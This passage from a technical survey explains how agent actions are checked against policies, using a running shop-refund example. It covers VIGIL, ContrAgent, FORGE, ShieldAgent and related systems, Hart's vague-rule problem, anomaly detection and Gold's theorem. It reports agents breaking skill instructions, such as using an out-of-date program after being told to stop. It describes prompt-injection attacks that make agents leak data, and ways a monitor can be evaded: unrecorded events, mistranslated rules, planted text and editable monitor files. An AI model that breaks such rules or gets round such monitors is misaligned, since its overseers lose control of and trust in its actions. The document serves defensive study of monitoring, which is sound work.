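Some secrecy rules are even harder to check, because no single trace shows whether the agent broke them. Suppose the shop's rule is that nobody may learn from the agent whether another person is a customer. Someone asks about a neighbour, and the agent replies, "I can't discuss that." This reveals nothing if the agent gives the same reply about everyone, but it reveals that the neighbour is a customer if the agent says "We have no such customer" about people who aren't. The trace is identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only this trace cannot determine whether the agent broke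 the rule.

Schneider's first condition excludes such rules, because whether information leaks in one run depends on what would have happened in others. He notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that a single run can break. For example, the shop could require the agent to give one fixed reply to every question about another person. A monitor can check this rule, but it will also flag harmless replies, such as one that passes on a message the neighbour left for the caller.

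### VIGIL

VIGIL (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. Skills often come with rules in ordinary language, such as "the agent must validate an archive before deleting the original files". VIGIL checks these rules in three stages.

VIGIL first converts the agent's tool calls into events of a uniform type. An agent may read a file through a shell command or a special tool, and VIGIL records either one as the same action. Each event contains the arguments by name, whether the call succeeded, and a limited extract of its output.

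Next, a language model drafts formal rules from the skill's documentation. It may use only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run, and a program rejects drafts that use anything else. The rule language has six basic forms:

- A must never happen.
- A may happen only after B.
- B must follow A.
- B must follow A within a given number of events.
- A must be resolved by the end of the run.
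- After A, C is forbidden until B happens.

In the last stage, VIGIL checks each rule with a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. It gives the solver the facts of the trace and the condition that the rule places on each event. If these cannot all be true, the trace breaks the rule, and a smallest set of contradictory conditions identifies the event at fault.

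Rule 1 has the second form, where A is a refund above $100 on order x and B is an approval for order x. A and B share the variable x, so an approval counts only for its own order. For event 6 of the violating trace, the rule requires an earlier approval for order 7302. The only approval among the facts is for order 7301, so the solver finds a contradiction and VIGIL reports event 6.

Every fact in a recorded trace is already known, so an ordinary program could get the same result by looping through the events. The solver has the advantage of handling all forms of rule in the same way and locating the violation. VIGIL's rule language has no operation for adding up amounts, so it cannot express Rule 2.

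Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two systems that check each call as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that read the whole trace.

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model reading the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
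| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's recall is 95.8% and its false-positive rate is exactly 10%, although Li and colleagues put it below 10% in the abstract. Its advantage over AgentSpec and Progent is expected on violations that depend on earlier events, because those two systems were given the closest rules they could express but no memory of the trace. When Li and colleagues removed VIGIL's ability to connect arguments to events, its recall fell to 63.9%. A monitor for Rule 1 would also lose recall if it could not read order numbers.

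Li and colleagues also chose test runs in a way that favours VIGIL. They excluded runs where the trace lacked the evidence to judge whether the rule was broken, or where the rule was ambiguous. The 95.8% therefore applies only to runs with sufficient evidence and a clear rule. On two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL's lead over the next best system almost disappeared.

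In a further study, Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. In one violation, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent's version check did not return the required version, but the agent used the program anyway. The study does not measure how many violations VIGIL missed.

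VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace, of which the language model's drafting took 4.05 and the solver 0.27. The model may draft different rules on another attempt, so only the last stage is certain to give the same verdict twice. Li and colleagues suggest storing the drafted rules for each skill to save time, which would also make the verdicts repeatable.

### Contracts that separate the agent from its environment

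When a monitor reports a broken rule, the fault may lie outside the agent. Suppose a defect makes the shop's approval tool return approvals without order numbers. The agent requests approval for order 5512, receives one, and pays the refund. The automaton for Rule 1 reports a violation because no approval in the trace names order 5512, but the shop should repair the tool rather than the agent.

Xiao and colleagues handle such cases with contracts, an idea from the engineering of physical systems such as vehicles. A contract consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. The shop's contract could assume that every approval names its order and guarantee that the agent pays no refund above $100 without an approval. ContrAgent checks the two separately and reports that the assumption has failed, that the agent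 has broken its guarantee, or that neither has happened so far.

ContrAgent can intervene in both cases during a run. When it scores a finished trace, however, a failed assumption cancels the guarantee, so any breach by the agent under that contract no longer counts against it. The shop should therefore keep its assumptions narrow. If it assumed that every tool works correctly, one failed order lookup would cancel all the agent's guarantees.

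ContrAgent also checks the contracts for conflicts before the agent runs, by testing whether any trace could satisfy them all. This finds rules that always conflict, but it would miss a conflict that arises only in some situations. In the midnight customer example, the agent had to refund a broken lamp within an hour, but no manager was awake to approve it. The check would pass these rules because some traces satisfy both, such as one in which a manager is awake or one in which nobody complains.

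The most informative test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks ask for something the procedure permits and others for something it forbids. Xiao and colleagues ran one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under four conditions:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
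| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Both methods that relied on a language model to apply the procedure blocked a lot of permitted work, while ContrAgent blocked almost none. With a weaker agent, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Rule-based monitors are attractive mainly because their verdict on a trace does not depend on which model produced the trace.

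There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The benchmark supplies each procedure as a graph of conditions, which is much closer to a formal rule than a company's written policy. Two of the three researchers list a company, Sponsio Labs, as an affiliation, and their software grew out of that company's open-source product. When the researchers replayed the same contracts on recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts do not cover, but this does not explain why the same contracts did much better in the live test.

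They also checked 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a later version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 completed no task reliably, meaning correctly and without a violation on all four attempts. If violations are ignored, it succeeded on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. Much of the gap came from the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Without that rule, the model completed between 19% and 59% of tasks reliably. An organisation that counts violations should therefore count them separately for each rule, because frequent but harmless violations of one rule may hide violations of the others.

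### The argument that a monitor guarantees compliance

Suppose the shop puts the automaton for Rule 1 in front of its refund tool. Its engineers might claim that the agent can no longer break the rule, whatever the language model does. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every event that matters to the rule passes the monitor.
2. The monitor receives a true record of each event.
3. The formal rule says what the policy means.
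4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

If the rule is a safety property and the monitor can refuse an event before it happens, the agent will never break the rule. This reasoning is valid, but each of its premises can fail. Parts of it already appear in James Anderson's 1972 "reference monitor", which, according to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, had to control every relevant event, be able to block it, and be safe from subversion.

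A monitor can miss a violation because the trace doesn't record it. In one of the violations that VIGIL missed, a script created an archive without encrypting it and deleted the original file without checking the archive first. This happened inside the script, so the trace contained only the call that started it. Recording events at a lower level would help in this case, but not with violations that consist only of words. Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on attacks in which text hidden in a tool's output gives the agent instructions. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the agent did what the attacker wanted in its written reply.

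Schneider similarly notes that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. The shop can meet this condition for Rule 1 as long as the refund tool is the agent's only way of paying a customer. If the shop later adds a tool for store credit, someone will have to decide whether credit counts as a refund and, if so, put that tool behind the monitor too.

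Events missing from the record can also cause false alarms. VIGIL treats them as if they did not happen, which it must do to detect a missing approval. If a manager approves a refund by telephone and the approval is not logged, VIGIL raises the same alarm as it would if the manager had never been asked.

The record can also be wrong. Suppose the refund tool pays a customer $140 but reports an error because the connection failed. The agent tries again, and the tool reports success. The customer has now received $280, but the counter for Rule 2 shows $140. Xiao and colleagues say that their counters rely on the surrounding software to report events accurately, and that protecting this channel is outside the scope of their work. The shop could reduce the risk by comparing the counter with the payment service's records each night.

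A formal rule can differ from the policy it is meant to express, and the monitor will then consistently enforce the wrong rule. One of VIGIL's false alarms occurred because the policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left the word "bulk" out of the formal rule, so moving a single appointment counted as a violation.

Finally, the agent may be able to influence the monitor. Schneider requires that the monitored program cannot write to the monitor's rules or current state. The shop's agent has four narrow tools, none of which gives it access to either. A coding agent with a shell may be able to change them if the monitor's files are on the same machine and it has write permission.

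VIGIL runs outside the agent, but an attacker could still influence it indirectly. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the documents an agent reads, and the language model that drafts the rules receives samples of text from the trace. An attacker could plant text there to try to get a weaker rule. VIGIL checks each draft's form and vocabulary, but this cannot establish that the draft matches the policy. An organisation could prevent this attack by drafting the rules before the agent runs and having a person approve them.

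## Translating a written policy into formal rules

Translating a policy into a formal rule can lose part of its meaning, as when VIGIL's calendar rule left out the word "bulk". Institutions such as universities and hospitals still mostly translate their policies by hand. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes how a registrar reads a paragraph, decides what it means and configures a system rule. It also reports that earlier rule-extraction software was 75 to 85% accurate on isolated tasks. When software does the translating, researchers call it autoformalisation, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) defines as turning informal language into formal statements that a machine can reason about.

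### Rule 3 in six steps

Translation starts by splitting the policy into single requirements. Rule 3 of the shop, which lets customer data go only to an address that the customer supplied, is already one sentence, but it is ambiguous. It could be read as allowing the agent to email one customer's order details to another customer, because a customer did supply that address. The shop surely means to forbid this, so the requirement becomes: "The agent may not send a customer's data to an address which that customer did not supply."

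The second step is to name the facts the requirement depends on. Here they are the address an email is sent to, the person whose data it contains, and the addresses that person has supplied.

The third step ties these facts to recorded events. The address is an argument of the email call. The simplest choice is to treat every address in the customer's messages as supplied, as the script by Nagarajan and colleagues did. Customer data is harder to detect, because a search for names and order numbers would miss a paraphrase such as "the lamp you bought in May". A cautious translator could instead treat every email the agent writes after looking up the customer's order as containing customer data, since the result may have influenced the text.

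The fourth step is to write the formal rule. The version below is in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog for its monitor, FORGE. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
HasData(e, c)     :- LookupResult(e, c).
HasData(e, c)     :- DependsOn(e, f), HasData(f, c).
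Supplied(c, addr) :- Message(m, c), MentionsAddress(m, addr).
Deny(a)           :- SendEmail(a, addr), HasData(a, c), not Supplied(c, addr).
```

Under the first two lines, an event carries customer c's data if it is the result of looking up her order or depends on another event that carries her data. The second line is recursive, so it covers chains of events of any length. Under the third line, the customer has supplied an address if one of her messages mentions it. The last line blocks any email that carries her data to an address she did not supply.

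Language models can also write such rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) restricts the model to filling in a small template, from which an ordinary program builds the formal policy. This prevents malformed rules but not rules with the wrong content.

The fifth step tests the rule on traces whose correct verdict a person has worked out from the prose:

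| What the agent does | Policy | Formal rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a confirmation to the address in the customer's message | allows | allows | correct pass |
| Sends her order details to a stranger's address | forbids | forbids | correct flag |
| Sends her order details to the address she gave when she registered | allows | forbids | false alarm |
| After a lookup, asks the warehouse to pack lamps better, without mentioning the customer | allows | forbids | false alarm |
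| Sends her order details to an address she mentioned only to say that she no longer uses it | forbids | allows | missed violation |

The last step is review by a person, who should have some authority over the policy because several of these cases need a decision from the shop. If an address from registration counts as supplied, one more line of Datalog removes the first false alarm. Exempting the warehouse's address would remove the second, but it would also let the agent send customer data there. The missed violation has no simple fix, because the program would have to determine why the customer mentioned the address. The shop could require the agent to read the address back to her and get her confirmation.

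### Coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo and colleagues check a translation for coverage and faithfulness. A translation has coverage if every requirement in the policy has at least one formal rule, and faithfulness if every formal rule has a requirement that justifies it. The shop's translation would lack coverage if nobody wrote a formal rule for Rule 4, and would lack faithfulness if a formal rule banned all email to the warehouse.

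A translation is perfect if the formal rules forbid exactly the traces that the policy forbids. Any other trace they forbid causes a false alarm, and any they fail to forbid is a missed violation. A single formal rule can make both kinds of error, as the draft of Rule 3 does, and other rules can't always correct them. In FORGE, any rule that denies an action overrides every rule that allows it, so one rule that forbids too much causes false alarms however good the others are.

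The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote by hand for FORGE has gaps of both kinds. Its formal rule on consent requires the customer to have confirmed something earlier in the conversation, but not necessarily the change the agent is about to make. The rule therefore allows the agent to change one booking after the customer has agreed only to a different one, much as the crude monitor for Rule 1 accepted approval for the wrong order. The prose policy also allows only one tool call at a time, but no formal rule covers this. With FORGE running, the airline agents still made several calls at once in 34% of the turns in which they used tools.

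A policy that forbids too much can make an agent much less useful without making it measurably safer, as a comparison on the AgentDojo benchmark shows. In this benchmark, text hidden in documents and other tool results is meant to redirect the agent. Palumbo and colleagues ran two formal policies on FORGE. The first, taken from FIDES, blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The second restricts calls according to where their arguments came from, so the agent may still write to an address that the user gave. Both policies reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to below 1%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 83.7% of its tasks without FORGE, 62.5% under the second policy and 33.2% under the first.

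### How FORGE checks a translation

FORGE can enforce policies that a person writes in Datalog, but it also has a procedure that uses a language model to translate prose policies into formal rules. The procedure first rewrites the policy as a numbered list of requirements, each with a single condition. Every formal rule must include a reference to the requirement it comes from. A program can then list the requirements without a rule and the rules without a requirement. This check finds omissions, but it cannot show that a rule expresses its requirement correctly.

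To test that, a language model translates each formal rule back into prose, and the procedure compares the result with the original text. The model doesn't see the original, because it might then read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule. For the draft of Rule 3, the back-translation might be: "The agent may not send an email influenced by a customer's order record to an address that appears in none of her messages." Comparing this with the policy shows that "supplied" has become "appears in".

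Another check concerns the labels on events in the log. Suppose the formal rule searches for messages from a "customer", but the shop's log labels that speaker "user". The rule is valid Datalog, so it produces no error, but the monitor would never find an address the customer supplied and would block every email that carries customer data. The procedure therefore derives its assumptions about labels from recorded runs and shows them alongside the rules.

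Finally, the procedure compares the formal policy's verdicts with those of a language model judge. It uses recorded runs in which no monitor intervened. For each tool call that FORGE would have checked, the judge reads the prose policy and the conversation up to that point and decides whether the call is allowed. The procedure revises the formal policy until the verdicts match, except where closer inspection shows that the judge was wrong.

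### Why agreement with a model judge is weak evidence

Palumbo and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on the airline policy, using recorded runs of ten tasks. All five translations reached agreement with the judge. The researchers then tested each translation on three other tasks, with five runs of each. All 15 runs succeeded with their handwritten policy and with two of the translations. The other three translations led to success in 14, 13 and 10 runs.

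Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which FORGE blocked a cancellation that it should have allowed. The airline permits a cancellation on any one of several grounds:

- The customer booked business class.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The customer made the booking within the last 24 hours.
- The customer has insurance and a reason that it covers, such as illness.

The translation's main fault was to require a covered reason for every cancellation, although the policy requires one only when the customer relies on insurance.

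The judge had not exposed this fault because it had evaluated only three proposed cancellations and rejected all of them. A formal rule that forbade every cancellation would have matched its verdicts equally well. Agreement on recorded runs shows only that the two sets match on those traces.

Agreement would be weak evidence even with many more runs, because the same underlying model wrote the translation and judged it. If the model misreads a requirement the same way both times, the error produces no disagreement. The procedure also revises the rules until the verdicts match, so agreement is not an independent test.

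A better test needs traces chosen with the rule in mind. Testing the cancellation rule on four permitted cancellations, one on each ground, would have revealed the error. Nagarajan and colleagues apply the same idea to amounts with their two spending limits. A person should decide the correct verdicts, at least for cases near the boundary.

The result on the three test tasks is also limited because the benchmark mainly scores whether the agent reaches the right outcome. This makes it easier to detect a translation that forbids too much than one that forbids too little. A translation could miss many violations and the agent could still succeed in all 15 runs.

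### What FORGE achieved with handwritten rules

The larger experiments mostly test enforcement, so their results are not evidence for automatic translation. In one, a document contained hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed a harmless email task every time. In another experiment, a group of agents for assessing drug risks queried a database 40 times without the required approval over 15 trials. FORGE blocked every such attempt, and the agents then obtained approval. All 15 final answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

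On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. It blocked 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those 68. The airline results varied by model, with GPT-5.2 rising from 63.0% to 77.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview falling from 82.5% to 81.0%. Some of the gain is probably chance, because among GPT-5.2's airline tasks in which FORGE blocked nothing, the share that succeeded on all four attempts still rose from 51.6% to 64.5%.

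With 32 agents running at once, the checks took a median of less than a millisecond per decision. Handwritten Datalog rules therefore seem practical for an organisation that has people to write and review them.

### Weighted rules and generated code

FORGE treats every formal rule as absolute, so it fully enforces even a mistranslated one. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a monitor that gives each rule a weight instead. A language model extracts requirements from documents such as the handbook of GitLab, a software company, and writes them as rules in temporal logic. It then revises them in rounds, splitting compound rules, replacing conditions that nobody could observe and merging duplicates.

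One of the examples shows how meaning gets lost. The extracted requirement forbids users from accessing, modifying, deleting or disseminating confidential information without authorisation, but the formal rule printed beneath it covers only deletion, though other rules may cover the other actions. The rule's list of facts also includes `user_authorized`, while its formula uses `is_authorized_user`. The first name suggests that a user gave permission and the second that a user has it, so a case could pass a check for one and fail a check for the other.

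For each type of action, ShieldAgent combines the relevant rules into a probabilistic circuit, a structure for calculating probabilities from weighted rules. It scores two possibilities, that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't. Each score is e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules that the possibility satisfies, and each probability is that score divided by the sum of both scores. ShieldAgent allows the action if the probability of acting minus the probability of not acting is at least a chosen threshold.

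Suppose Rule 3 is the only relevant rule and the proposed email breaks it. If the rule has a weight of 2, the probability of sending the email is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and the probability of not sending it is 0.88, a difference of −0.76. With a weight of 0.2, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, a difference of −0.10. If the threshold is −0.2, ShieldAgent blocks the email in the first case and allows it in the second, although it lists the broken rule in both.

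ShieldAgent learns the rules' weights from traces labelled safe or unsafe. The method's main attraction is that a badly translated rule that causes many false alarms should end up with a low weight. But a correct rule could also get a low weight if few of the labels depend on it, so an organisation should not let training set the weight of a rule it means to be absolute.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on traces from web agents, half of which contained violations. The figures below are averages over two kinds of attack on the agents:

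| Monitor | Correct verdicts | Compliant traces flagged | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 75% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-4o checking one rule at a time | 82% | 17% | 72% |
| GuardAgent | 83% | 13% | 63% |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 90% |

These results show that ShieldAgent detects violations of its extracted rules well, but not that the extraction was faithful. Chen and colleagues created the violations by attacking an agent until it broke one of those same rules, so any requirement lost in extraction would also be missing from the test.

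*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) checks an agent's actions by generating code. A language model reads the rules and the agent's log, writes a plan for checking them, and turns the plan into a short program, whose result decides whether the action goes ahead. In the paper's own tests, GuardAgent was right in over 98% of cases about access to hospital records and over 83% of cases about web tasks. The hospital rules are almost formal already, because they specify which databases and columns each of three staff roles may see. The web rules are short too, for example that a user without a driving licence may not rent a car, but the model also has to recognise which tasks they apply to.

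Each program gives the same result every time it runs, but GuardAgent writes a new program for each case, so two identical traces may get different checks. Nobody reviews the code before it runs.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) avoids this by storing each rule with its checking code, so that a person can review both. Each rule states which event triggers it, what to check and how to respond. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a description of the agent, some sample rules and, for two of the three kinds of agent, examples of risky cases. The rules caught 87% of risky programs in new cases and kept a self-driving car within the law in five of eight scenarios. For a household robot, the results table gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, but the same number is called precision in the abstract, where recall is 70.96%, so it is unclear how many risky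 cases the rules missed. The experiment also did not test translation, because o1 was not given a written policy.

### Rule 4 and the vehicles in the park

Rule 4, which forbids the agent from making unreasonable promises, fails at the third step. Someone can name the fact the rule depends on, that a promise is unreasonable, but can't establish it from any recorded event.

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Suppose the park's managers formalise the rule as "Nothing with a motor may enter." A sensor at the gate could check this, but the rule would keep out an electric wheelchair and admit a horse and cart.

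Hart's example supports an argument that a vague rule has no faithful formal version:

1. A formal rule places every trace on one side of a line, forbidden or allowed.
2. A vague rule leaves some traces undecided, even for a reader who knows all the facts.
3. A faithful version would decide only what the original rule decides.

The set of behaviours that a written policy forbids has no exact boundary, so any formal version of the policy adds decisions that the policy does not contain.

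Whoever writes a policy can settle such cases in advance. The shop could say that a promise is unreasonable if it offers a delivery date earlier than the carrier's estimate, a refund larger than the price paid, or any service the shop does not provide. A formal rule can then express the amended policy accurately. Wang and colleagues do something similar for a robot that must not damage things with water. Their rule lets it pour only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. But settling cases is policymaking, and a translator or language model should not do it unnoticed.

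In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart himself gave a reason to limit the practice. He argued that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that fixing a word's meaning in advance prejudges cases they know nothing about. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, added a case in which even the settled meaning misleads. A town wants to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule probably did not mean to exclude it. The shop's list would fail in a similar way on a promise that a repaired lamp will never break again, because no item covers it.

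Two techniques for handling vague rules do not resolve this difficulty. One, used in ShieldAgent, assumes that concrete conditions are more distinctive, so it looks for vague rules by measuring how closely the wording of their conditions resembles that of other conditions. This can fail because "refund above $100" and "refund above $300" are both exact but have similar wording, while "unreasonable promise" is vague but may resemble nothing else in the policy.

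A Datalog rule in FORGE can include a language model's judgement. Palumbo and colleagues used this in a system where one agent asks another when the second agent's owner is free, and the answer must not reveal why he is busy. The first draft of one answer mentioned medical appointments and a dinner with his parents. The model flagged this, FORGE blocked the answer, and the next draft gave only the times. The Datalog rule is exact, but its result depends on the model, and they acknowledge that clever wording could get past the model. A version for Rule 4 would work the same way, with a learned monitor classifying what counts as unreasonable.

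The argument also assumes that a monitor must decide every case. The shop could write one formal rule for promises that are clearly unreasonable and another for replies that are clearly harmless, such as a bare confirmation of a refund, and send everything else to a person or a learned monitor. Both rules could be faithful, because neither covers the debatable cases. The usefulness of this approach depends on how many of the agent's replies fall between the two rules, which the shop can measure by running both on last month's traces.

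## Learning what acceptable behaviour looks like

Formal rules take time to write, and the shop may never have a complete formal version of Rule 4. But it has thousands of stored traces from days when nothing seemed to go wrong. A monitor can learn from these how the agent normally behaves and flag any run that departs from it, without being given the rules. This is the anomaly detection that Ko weighed against written specifications, and it helps only to the extent that unusual runs are the ones that break rules.

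### Windows of three tool calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) presents such a monitor for Unix programs like sendmail, which delivers email. The monitor reads the names of a program's system calls and ignores their arguments. It slides a short window along traces of normal operation and records which calls follow each call, and how many places later, within the window. To check a new trace, it counts the pairs of calls within the window that it has not recorded at that distance. The mismatch rate is this count divided by the total number of pairs in the trace.

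The same method works on the shop's tool calls. Suppose the window is three calls long and the shop trains the monitor on three compliant traces:

- lookup, approval, refund, email (a $140 refund)
- lookup, refund, email (a $40 refund)
- lookup, email (a question about a delivery date)

The store then contains these pairs:

| Tool call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| lookup | approval, refund, email | refund, email |
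| approval | refund | email |
| refund | email | nothing |
| email | nothing | nothing |

One day a customer gives the order number and the price in her first message, so the agent asks the manager for approval before looking up the order. The trace is approval, lookup, refund, email. Two of its five pairs are new: a lookup right after an approval, and a refund two places after an approval. The mismatch rate is 40%, although the agent followed all four rules.

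Later the agent pays a $150 refund that no manager approved. The trace is lookup, refund, email, the same as for the $40 refund, so the mismatch rate is zero. The monitor cannot distinguish the two refunds because it doesn't record amounts.

The shop could record refunds above $100 as a separate type of call. A large refund right after a lookup would then be a new pair, and the monitor would flag it. But someone has to choose $100 as the threshold, which requires already knowing Rule 1. With a threshold of $200, the monitor would miss the $150 refund again.

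The violating trace with orders 7301 and 7302 gets a high score. Four of its seven pairs are new, because no training trace contained two lookups or two refunds. A compliant trace in which the second lamp cost $90 and needed no approval would get the same score. Once the shop adds that trace to the training set, the violating trace has no mismatches either.

### Results on sendmail

To build the store for sendmail, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding. These produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the store held only about 1,500 pairs. In the run that Forrest and colleagues plotted, new pairs almost stopped appearing after about 3,000 calls. They expected many other programs to be as regular, because a program's code is mostly static and makes its system calls at fixed places.

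They then compared other traces with the store, using a separate store for the printing program lpr:

| Trace | Mismatch rate, window of six |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of attack on sendmail, five runs | 1.5 to 4.2% |
| Attack on lpr | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail alias called "decode" | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mailboxes that forward to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

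Every attack left some trace, which is impressive for a method that uses no information about attacks. But the forwarding loop, an innocent mistake, scored six times as high as the decode attack, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would flag the loop too. The experiment also gives no false-positive rate. The standard messages had no mismatches because the researchers had added every mismatch from normal mail to the store.

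### Inferring an automaton or a formula

Few people could read 1,500 pairs and tell whether they make sense. Specification mining also learns from traces, but its output is a formal rule that a person can review.

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) infers an automaton from the calls that programs make to a software library. Its system first links events that share a value, such as a lookup and a later refund with the same order number. An expert has to specify which arguments can create these links. The system then builds a short sequence of linked events around each event of a chosen type, such as each refund, and replaces the values with general names. "Lookup 5512, approval 5512, refund 5512" becomes "lookup x, approval x, refund x", so runs about different orders can be compared.

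A learning algorithm then arranges the sequences in a tree, where each path from the root is one sequence, and merges points that are likely to have the same continuations. The result is an automaton with a probability on each transition. Because of the merging, the automaton accepts some sequences that were not in the training set. Finally, the system removes transitions that a run is unlikely to use, and a person reviews the rest.

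This method tracks which values are the same, so it could learn that an approval and a refund concern the same order. But it ignores how large the values are, so it treats a $40 refund like a $140 one and would learn from the shop's traces that approval is optional.

Mining a formula can be simpler. A program takes a template such as "A may happen only after B", fills in every pair of tools, and keeps the formulas that hold in all the training traces. From the shop's three traces, it keeps three formulas: refunds, approvals and emails may each happen only after a lookup. None of these is in the policy, and the one about approvals would flag the harmless run in which the agent asked the manager before doing a lookup. The program doesn't find Rule 1, because it discards "Refunds only after approval" when it reaches the $40 refund, which had no approval before it.

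Ammons and colleagues tested their system on a published rule for copying and pasting in the X11 window system. The rule requires a program that claims the selected text to pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. The system did not find the rule when they trained it on runs of all their example programs, because several runs broke it. So they began with one run that an expert had accepted and went through 15 others one at a time. Whenever a run did not fit the current automaton, the expert either added it to the training set or rejected it as a violation.

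Four runs fitted the automaton. Of the 11 that did not, two contained bugs, three broke the rule harmlessly, and six were acceptable runs that the automaton was still too narrow to cover. Most of those six came early, and Ammons and colleagues expected the share of false alarms to keep falling. The final automaton had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the written rule. Building it took a good deal of expert work, including picking out the frequently used part of the automaton by hand because there were too few runs for the system to do so.

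### Gold's theorem

Any method that learns from examples has to decide how far to generalise. If the agent made at most four lookups in any training trace, is a run with five acceptable? Ammons and colleagues relate this difficulty to a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. People often misstate the theorem, and Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out its exact conditions. Gold wrote about languages and sentences, but the theorem applies equally to rules and traces if a rule is simply the set of traces it permits:

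- The learner knows a class of possible rules, one of which is the true one.
- It receives an endless sequence of traces that the true rule permits. Every permitted trace appears at least once, in any order, and no forbidden trace appears.
- After each trace it guesses a rule. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes again.
- It learns the class if it succeeds for every rule in the class and every such sequence.

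Another class contains the rules "at most one lookup per run", "at most two lookups", "at most three" and so on without end, together with "any number of lookups". Each limit permits everything the previous one permits and more, and "any number of lookups" permits exactly the runs that at least one of the limits permits. By Gold's theorem, no learner can learn a class with this structure.

For any given learner, the proof constructs a sequence of traces on which the learner fails. The sequence starts with traces that contain at most one lookup, until the learner settles on "at most one". It then adds traces with two lookups until the learner settles on "at most two", and continues in this way. If the learner never settles on the current limit, the sequence stays within that limit forever, and the learner fails to learn it. If the learner settles every time, it changes its guess infinitely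 often, so it fails to learn the rule "any number of lookups", which permits every trace in the sequence.

The result covers every possible learner, so a larger neural network or a better memory does not help. It also covers learners that choose among all finite automata, because an automaton can express each of these rules.

However, as Johnson stresses, the theorem concerns classes of rules and does not make any single rule unlearnable. If the shop knew that some limit on lookups existed, a learner could always guess the smallest limit that fits the traces so far, and it would eventually be right. Labelled violations would help too, since one forbidden run with eight lookups would rule out the hypothesis that any number is allowed.

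The theorem also requires infinitely many possible traces. If the shop ends every run after 20 tool calls and considers only the names of the tools, the number of traces is finite, so the theorem no longer applies. A learner could then wait until it had seen every permitted trace. But four tools allow over a trillion different sequences of 20 calls, so this helps little in practice.

Finally, Gold requires the learner to find exactly the right rule, but a monitor that is right about nearly all runs may be good enough. Ammons and colleagues relax Gold's requirement by looking for an automaton whose probabilities are close to those of the process that produced the traces. Even this problem has no efficient general solution, so they use a method that works well in practice but has no guarantee.

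The theorem explains why the shop can't tell from compliant traces alone whether a fifth lookup is acceptable. The answer depends on something its engineers chose, such as the length of the window or the level at which a score counts as unusual. The theorem doesn't show that anomaly detection is useless.

### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a detector for agents that reads the text of each step as well as the order of the steps. It uses an existing language model to turn the task and each step into separate lists of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One small neural network compresses the task's list to 128 numbers. Another reads the steps' lists in order and compresses the whole sequence to 128 numbers. A third tries to reconstruct the steps from the compressed sequence.

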